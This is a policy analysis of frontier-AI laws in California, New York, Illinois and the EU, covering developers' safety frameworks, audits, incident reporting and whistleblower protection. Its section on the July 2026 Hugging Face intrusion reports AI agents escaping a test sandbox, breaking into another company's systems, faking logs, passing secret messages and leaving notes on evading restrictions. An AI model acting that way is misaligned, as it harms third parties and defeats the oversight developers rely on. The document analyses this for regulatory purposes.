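Anthropic made the largest change to its framework on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. In the previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly promised "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It now lists the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

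This ended the implied promise to pause. It also turned a commitment to protect more capable future models against theft by state-backed attackers into a recommendation. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had in place. It also promised a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at similar cost. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is a much weaker promise than a commitment to pause.

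In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: test results were too ambiguous to make a convincing public case about risk, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and a company would struggle to meet the higher requirements alone. It did mention SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code, but as evidence that its policy had helped shape the law. Anthropic complained that governments were doing too little, so it could not rely on competitors to take the same precautions.

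Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law probably did not prompt it. The law could still have influenced the later drafts. The company's stated reasons can't rule this out, because a company would be unlikely to announce that it was promising less to avoid penalties.

The rewrite also did little to reduce Anthropic's legal risk, and the 30-day rule did not apply to it, because the company had already named a separate document as its framework under SB 53. The law may even have preserved some commitments. According to Williams and Freund, the February rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks from the voluntary policy, along with its references to cyber operations. The compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 covers all of these. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological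 weapons and some cyberattacks, so Anthropic could not drop these subjects from its compliance framework, though the law does not control how much it promises on them.

OpenAI provides better evidence that enforcement discourages promises. It writes that it designed its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 "to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws. According to OpenAI's announcement, practices that go beyond those requirements remain in the Preparedness Framework, as does the rule behind the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

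If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until May, the company replaced a specific binding promise with a looser one, and SB 53 required it to justify the change publicly. OpenAI may still follow the old rule in practice, but it now keeps that rule in a document it does not present as its legal framework, as one would expect from a company trying to limit its legal exposure.

Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, apparently without a separate compliance document. It may need one less than its competitors do, because its framework leaves more to the company's judgement. The law probably did not prompt this discretionary wording, which was already in the framework in 2025.

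The evidence so far does not show that the laws caused companies to weaken their safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave legal penalties as a reason for dropping a promise. The laws' more visible effect is that both companies now keep their more ambitious promises outside the documents they have named for legal compliance.

### What it costs to weaken a promise

Defenders of the American laws can reply that weakening a framework is difficult because the company has to explain itself in public. Anthropic's rewrite shows that this difficulty is real, even for a voluntary policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many informed outsiders saw the rewrite as a broken commitment, and that some concluded that companies' safety promises were worthless. Karnofsky describes the revision as long and laborious.

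Anthropic went ahead despite the criticism, but its explanation persuaded some readers. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first and later took a more positive view, partly because they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. Karnofsky argues that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but that changing a policy should not always be hard. A duty to justify changes roughly fits that aim, since a company with good reasons can easily meet it.

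SB 53 does not specify how good or detailed a developer's justification for changing its framework must be. Anthropic wrote in its log that it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader can't tell from that phrase whether the threshold became stricter or looser. The same explanation for a change to a developer's legal framework might well satisfy the statute.

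The ban on false statements makes it riskier to invent a reason. If a company relaxed its filter to save money and claimed that the filter had never worked, the Attorney General could use internal test results to show that the claim was false. The ban is much less useful against a reason that is vague but true.

Neither rule addresses another problem, which is that a developer has to justify only changes to its framework. A company that promises outside testing in its first framework and later drops the promise must explain why, while a rival that never made the promise has nothing to explain. The update rule gives a cautious company another reason to leave a promise out from the beginning. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to lower their commitments without publishing more information in return.

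California could reduce this problem by requiring developers to end each yearly review with a short public statement. The developer would list which commitments it had met, which it had changed, and which of its safety promises it had left out of its legal framework, with reasons. A company that had promised little from the start would then also have to explain why.

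## How would a regulator learn that a framework was not followed?

In California, officials will usually learn that a developer has broken its framework only if someone tells them. SB 53 does not provide for inspections, and developers write their own accounts of what they did in the documents they publish or send to the state. An employee might report a breach, or an outsider might notice one by comparing a company's documents. Illinois will require yearly independent audits starting in 2028, and signatories to the EU Code must keep records that the AI Office can request. Every regime also requires companies to report serious incidents, but the American definition is narrow. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a California official said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

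### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. If a company becomes a large frontier developer after that date, the duty begins 90 days after it qualifies. No earlier American law required such an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

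The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did. Suppose a framework requires a safety committee to approve every release after seeing the results of a biological weapons test. The auditor could pick a release, ask for the committee's minutes and the test records, and compare their dates. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

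The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The act also doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly count, but a firm that earned half its income from advising the developer might argue that it had no such interest.

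The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid notes and copies. These restrictions are understandable for documents that would help a thief, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding later.

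In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

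Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact that version too. The act also exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. If a developer redacted its description of a deviation on trade secret grounds, officials would at least see that something was missing and could ask about it.

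An audit can only be as demanding as the framework, because an auditor can only check what the developer promised to do. Suitable auditors may also be scarce. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, found that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. The shortage may matter less for compliance audits, because comparing minutes with test records takes different skills from testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

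California and New York require developers only to describe how they use third parties and to summarise in each transparency report how far outside evaluators took part. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The Code requires qualified independent evaluators to assess a signatory's models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven to be comparably safe or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The evaluators must have adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not settle how much access is adequate, and companies have typically given outside evaluators little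 access, information or time. It also does not require a yearly audit of compliance.

Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. This definition is stricter than the Illinois rule, and the firm that earned half its income from one developer would probably fail it. The signatory must include any available reports by its evaluators in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. It must also explain its choice of outside evaluator, or justify not using one.

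These evaluators study the model, so they may find that it is dangerous without learning whether the company followed its framework. The Illinois auditor studies the company and may find full compliance even if the company's model is dangerous.

The AI Office has to rely mainly on the signatory's own records to check compliance. A signatory must keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions by which it manages systemic risk, so that it can prove on request that it is following the Code. It must keep detailed descriptions of its tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The list of failures in the yearly framework assessment would be the most direct evidence of a breach, but the signatory writes that list itself.

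### Summaries of risk from internal use

Companies use their most capable models in-house, often before releasing them, and outsiders cannot observe this use. All three states therefore require a large frontier developer to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers normally send these summaries every three months, but the states have different rules for changing that interval.

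California lets the developer specify another "reasonable schedule" by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The New York State Senate's version lets the developer request another schedule, but the state's office must agree to it. Illinois's text also mentions the agency's agreement, but does not make clear whether the agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to later updates.

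If a developer in California decided to report once a year, officials could object only that the schedule was unreasonable. Between reports, the developer could train a new model, use it in-house for months and replace it before officials read anything about it. In New York, the three-month interval would apply until the office agreed to change it.

A summary could reveal a breach if it did not mention an assessment that the developer had promised in its framework. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that carried out none has nothing to summarise, and officials would have to notice the omission themselves. Officials also do not automatically receive the test results behind the summary. All three states exempt these documents from their public records laws, so journalists and researchers cannot compare them with the published framework.

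In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the internal-use summaries, but only the Attorney General can bring a penalty case. SB 53 expressly allows the office to pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but the clause does not mention the summaries. New York's office may share the summaries it receives with other parts of government and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

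### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states require developers to report the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
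- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws until serious harm followed.

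| Regime | Deadline | When the deadline starts to run |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk |
| EU Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
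| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code: a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code: other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline starts once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. California's rule is looser because a company could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police, so the office that administers the law may not receive it.

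The required contents of the report also affect whether officials could spot a breach. An American developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. Under the Code, the company must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An official could compare that analysis with the company's framework. The company must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and submit a final version within 60 days of resolving it.

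Companies may hesitate to send regulators evidence that their own safeguards failed. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has tried to reassure them that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state offices. California's office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The public will learn about incidents from yearly reports of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These reports may help legislators see how often incidents happen, but they will not show which company had them.

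### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 incident began with an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the company's account. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the models to an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems, although OpenAI had not told them to attack another company.

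Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated with OpenAI's permission. They found that AI agents (models working on a task without supervision) had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

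At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. For three of the four kinds of incident, that seems clearly right:

| Kind of incident | What happened | Did OpenAI have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights, with death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries | No |
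| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no reported harm near the required scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported deaths or injuries | No |
| Deception of the developer | Agents faked logs during a test of hacking ability | Arguable |

The text of SB 53 is less clear than KQED's coverage suggests. KQED reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law's deception category requires no injury, and the exclusion applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If agents faked their logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, their conduct met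 most of the definition of the deception category.

It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that it did not, because the company had removed its usual filters and the agents were only looking for test answers. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and hundreds of agents had done both. The state's conclusion is open to doubt. Snow may not have known about the faked logs, however, because METR and Redwood published their findings about two weeks after the hearing.

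The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the Legislature did not intend for AI companies to report every cyber incident under SB 53. That limit is sensible, because many minor reports would make the serious ones harder to find. But California could avoid that problem by requiring a report only when a developer's own model breaks into someone else's systems without permission. The Code's five-day category already includes cyberattacks involving a signatory's model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose the intrusion to the AI Office.

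A report to California would not have settled whether OpenAI had followed its framework, because the duty to report depends mostly on harm, while a breach depends on whether the company did what it promised. OpenAI could have lost control of its models while fully complying with a weak framework. It could also have broken several promises during a test that harmed nobody.

The outside investigation did not settle the question either. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to the materials needed to judge compliance, but might not see them until months after the event.

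### How officials and legislators responded

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company may have violated state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They could not rely on a frontier AI law because none of them represents California, New York or Illinois.

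Their letter, which draws on public reporting, describes several earlier warnings. An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's restrictions. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all its records of this and any previous intrusions, of its oversight of evaluations, and of any concerns about the safety of its testing. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report wrongdoing. Officials could learn far more from these records than from a short incident report about whether the company followed its framework, but a request to preserve documents does not entitle them to read those documents.

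The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it showed that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. Developers use such tests to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities, so if OpenAI stopped testing but kept training and releasing models, it would know less about the risks. A short pause to improve how the models are confined is easier to defend.

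Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. By September he was arguing that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it contained several ways to trigger the state's involvement, and that the people who had called his warnings science fiction had been wrong. He may be right about the reporting rule. It is harder to know whether SB 1047's audits would have prevented the attack, since an auditor might have approved OpenAI's test environment without finding the flaw that the models exploited.

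Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", which had then been in force for more than seven months. In November *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, concluded that the state needs to ensure companies report enough information on serious incidents, and to build up the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies' claims.

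### Why climate reports are easier to check

Under the EU's corporate sustainability reporting directive, a company must have an outside firm check its sustainability report every year, including any transition plan the report discloses. The company's financial auditor usually does this, though member states can allow other accredited firms to do it. The auditor provides "limited assurance", which means it does enough work to state that it found nothing to suggest the report was materially wrong. The EU had intended to move later to "reasonable assurance", the higher standard that applies to financial accounts, but it abandoned that move in the 2026 reform that repealed Article 22.

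Auditors can check emissions partly because companies measure the activities that cause them. A factory's gas meter and fuel bills show how much fuel it burned, and burning a cubic metre of natural gas produces about two kilograms of carbon dioxide. An auditor can repeat the calculation and compare the total with the previous year's. Emissions from suppliers and customers are much less certain because companies often estimate them, but the estimates are still in tonnes.

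A developer's adherence to its framework is harder to observe. Many promises concern a single event, such as running a test before a release, so a company could comply for most of the year and still fail when it mattered. Others depend on judgement, such as whether a safeguard was adequate. Most of the evidence is in internal records, and even these may be unreliable. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had faked some of their own logs. An auditor would need to compare such logs with records that the models could not alter.

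Emissions figures do not prove that a company followed its climate plan, either. A steelmaker's emissions may fall because it sold less steel. The auditor of a sustainability report checks whether the company reported properly, but does not certify that it carried out its plan. Illinois's AI legislation goes further by requiring auditors to state whether a developer substantially complied with a section that includes the duty to follow its framework.

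Developers could make it easier to check whether they followed their frameworks by publishing figures that can be audited. Each year, a company could report how many models it had released or put into extensive internal use, and how many of those had first undergone every test promised in its framework. An auditor could check those numbers against dated records, much as auditors now check a factory's fuel bills.

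## What protection do whistleblowers have?

California protects any employee who tells the authorities that a developer has broken its framework, but not the contractors who do much of the safety testing. It also protects a smaller group of employees who report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but the state's general labour law covers more people and more kinds of danger than California's. The EU's rules cover the widest range of people, including contractors and former staff, and have applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

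AI employees were asking for protection before any American state had a frontier AI law. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

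A legal duty to follow a plan partly solves this second problem. Now that California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, an employee can report a skipped safety test as a violation of state law.

### Who can report what in California

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107. It protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

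It is uncertain how many people that includes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, sets out a broad and a narrow reading. Unlike the list for company reports, the Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents includes a theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property. Anyone who works on information security helps to prevent such thefts, so a large share of a developer's staff could qualify on the broad reading, while only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks would qualify on the narrow one. A court may have to decide between them, and an employee who wrongly assumes they are covered could lose their job with no remedy under this chapter.

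SB 53 protects covered employees who report a violation of the act, or a catastrophic risk that creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but not proof. The report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not retaliate against an employee for such a report or use a policy or contract to prevent one.

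Other employees have to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. This includes violations of SB 53, so an engineer on a product team is protected if they report that the company ignored its framework, published a false statement about it or failed to report an incident.

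| What the person reports | Covered employee | Any other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of SB 53, including a failure to follow the framework | Protected | Protected under section 1102.5 | Not protected |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A smaller danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

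The smaller dangers matter because a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not be serious enough to report. An employee would also have to estimate the scale of a harm that has never happened. Suppose an OpenAI employee had noticed in June 2026 that the company's test environment was not properly sealed. The models that escaped it in July did far less than $1 billion in damage, so an early warning might not have qualified unless the employee had good reason to expect something much worse.

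Neither law expressly protects someone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. An agreement like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo could not stop a covered employee from writing to the Attorney General, but it might still stop them from criticising the company publicly.

The list of recipients for a covered employee's warning about a catastrophic danger is also slightly odd. It omits the Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports from companies, but includes the Attorney General, although LawAI finds no clear mandate for that office to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

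### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

To send monthly updates to an anonymous person, a company needs something like a secure mailbox that both sides can use. The statute does not specify one, and it does not forbid the company from trying to identify who wrote the report. If only 30 people may use the channel and the report describes a test that four of them ran, the company will have few people to suspect. LawAI adds that the statute does not define "reasonable", so a company could let its own lawyers run the channel, though their duty is to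 the company.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they had reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely reported a weakly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and dismissed them.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights, through permanent notices at work or in writing once a year. Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees it has reviewed, which should give the first official evidence of whether anyone is using these rules.

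### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

SB 53 divides the burden of proof between the employee and the company. Suppose a covered employee reports a skipped test in March and the company dismisses her in May. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, perhaps using the dates and her manager's emails. It need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. It might succeed if it had documented her poor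 work since the previous year, but probably not if it began collecting complaints in April.

A whistleblower can also ask a court for an injunction, for instance to get her job back while the case continues. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, and the court must consider whether refusing the injunction would deter other employees from speaking up. The company can't suspend the injunction by appealing. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

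Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the chapter for omitting compensatory and punitive damages and a time limit for suing, and predicts further litigation as a result. The omission may be less serious than it sounds, because the new remedies add to those under other state laws, and LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for insiders at AI companies, considers this no meaningful deterrent in an industry where many employees earn several hundred thousand dollars a year.

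### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended in June 2025 that the state protect all employees, contractors and third parties. Legislators replaced the bill's broad definition with the current one between 2 and 5 September, days before the final vote, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which compared the drafts.

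Several early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to know that a risk would cause enough damage. The newspaper also found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, railways and motor vehicles protect contractors and cover any safety hazard. Senator Wiener's office would not say who had asked for the changes, but acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies.

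An employee can report a breach of the framework before anyone has been hurt. The Public Press overstates the limits on protection when it reports that employees are protected only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a mass-casualty event. It appears to have read the list of critical safety incidents as a list of what people may report, but the statute uses that list to define who is a covered employee.

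Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies, and that the developers had a legitimate interest in keeping their trade secrets. Wiener argued that the law breaks new ground by protecting people who report an unsafe practice that may be legal. It does go further than California's general whistleblower law in this respect, but New York and federal transport laws already protected such people.

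Gandhi's concern about trade secrets would be a good reason not to protect leaks to the press, but it is a weaker reason to exclude contractors from reporting to the Attorney General. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing the reports. Its reasonable cause requirement already excludes malicious or careless reports. Letting contractors report confidentially too would have given officials more information with little risk to the companies' secrets.

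### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects whistleblowers in every industry. The New York State Senate provided that the act does not limit rights under existing law. Davis Wright Tremaine's statement that New York "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely" is therefore correct only for the act.

Section 740 covers current and former employees, and individual independent contractors who have no employees. They may report a practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". No minimum number of deaths applies, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. From 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, a developer's failure to follow its framework will count as illegal conduct under Section 740.

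New York's law normally requires a whistleblower to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, while an employee in California can go straight to the Attorney General. New York allows exceptions if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or the whistleblower reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

The Illinois General Assembly copied most of California's chapter, including the definition of a covered employee, the notices and the anonymous channel. The channel requires the same monthly and quarterly updates as California's, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as an improvement on California's law. Illinois added its emergency management agency to the list of those who may receive a report, but left out California's rules on the burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees. The act also creates no private right to sue, and its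 list of punishable violations does not include retaliation.

A whistleblower in Illinois will therefore depend mainly on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which legislators amended at the same time. It now forbids any employer to retaliate against an employee who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a violation of the AI act. The new clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee could argue that it covers talking to a journalist. The Whistleblower Act's general clauses on illegal or dangerous practices do specify the recipient. They already protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an ordinary employee in Illinois can warn officials about a danger that would be too small for a protected report in California.

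The Illinois act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports under "Section 30" from freedom of information requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to review their whistleblower policies and anonymous channels before the rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators could also correct the reference before then.

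### The European rules

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/1937) to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models took effect. The AI Office opened an online channel for reports in November 2025, so for about eight months the directive did not protect people who used it to report breaches of the Act. The channel is encrypted and accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can send follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

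The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees and subcontractors' staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation because of the report. LawAI considers California's lack of protection for colleagues and relatives a strong deterrent to reporting, because both partners in a Bay Area couple often work in AI.

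A whistleblower can report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. The recipient must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Going public is protected only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public interest is in imminent danger. If the company then harms the whistleblower, a court must presume retaliation unless the company proves it had another reason. In California, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal.

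The directive protects reports of breaches, including reasonable suspicions of breaches that are very likely to happen, but not reports of danger that involve no breach. This limit matters less than it would in California because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a serious danger that a company ignores will usually also be a suspected breach.

The Code of Practice lists examples of signs of a healthy risk culture, including not retaliating against whistleblowers and telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy. Because these are examples, a signatory that punished a whistleblower would not automatically have broken the Code, but would find it hard to show that its culture was healthy.

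### Climate plans and the rights of outsiders

Article 30 of the EU due diligence directive also applied the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the due diligence directive's duties, which originally included the Article 22 duty on climate transition plans. A consultant who discovered that a steelmaker had never tried to carry out its plan would have had the same protection as an AI contractor has now. Article 22 has since been repealed, so the consultant would no longer have a breach of that duty to report.

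The climate regime gave considerably stronger rights to people with no connection to the company. Under Article 26 of the due diligence directive, any person or organisation could submit a "substantiated concern" to the supervisory authority if they had reason to believe, based on objective circumstances, that a company was breaking the rules. The authority had to assess the concern within an appropriate time and tell the person the result and the reasons for it. Anyone with a legitimate interest could ask a court or another independent body to review the decision, or a failure to decide. For example, a campaign group could have submitted a concern that a cement company's new kilns conflicted with its published plan, and the authority would have had to respond.

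No American AI law contains such a right. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state offices, but breaking a promise in a framework usually doesn't count as a critical safety incident. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, could publish its complaint and write to officials, but it had no legal right to a reply.

The EU AI Act is only slightly more open to outside complaints about general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a risk. Other people have a general right to complain to market surveillance authorities about breaches of the Act, but those authorities mostly supervise AI products rather than the models behind them.

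California could copy the climate procedure fairly easily. Frameworks and transparency reports are already public, so outside researchers can compare them, and a duty to answer well-founded complaints would require some state staff time. The procedure would work best for promises that outsiders can check using public information, since they still would not see a test that the company skipped and did not mention.

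### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law. The bill would cover current and former employees and provide reinstatement, back pay and compensation for those who suffer retaliation, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

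In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but neither step made the whistleblower amendment law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

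### A contractor and a skipped evaluation

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help people with biological weapons before releasing it. It hires a self-employed specialist for six months to run these tests. She learns that the company has released a model without testing it, and she tells the authorities. A week later the company ends her contract.

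| Regime | Did the developer break the law? | Is the contractor protected? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, by not following its framework | Probably not, unless a court treats her as an employee |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, if she first tried to tell the company or an exception applies |
| Illinois in 2027 | Not by skipping the test alone, because the framework duty starts in 2028 | Only if she counts as an employee and reports a substantial danger or another violation |
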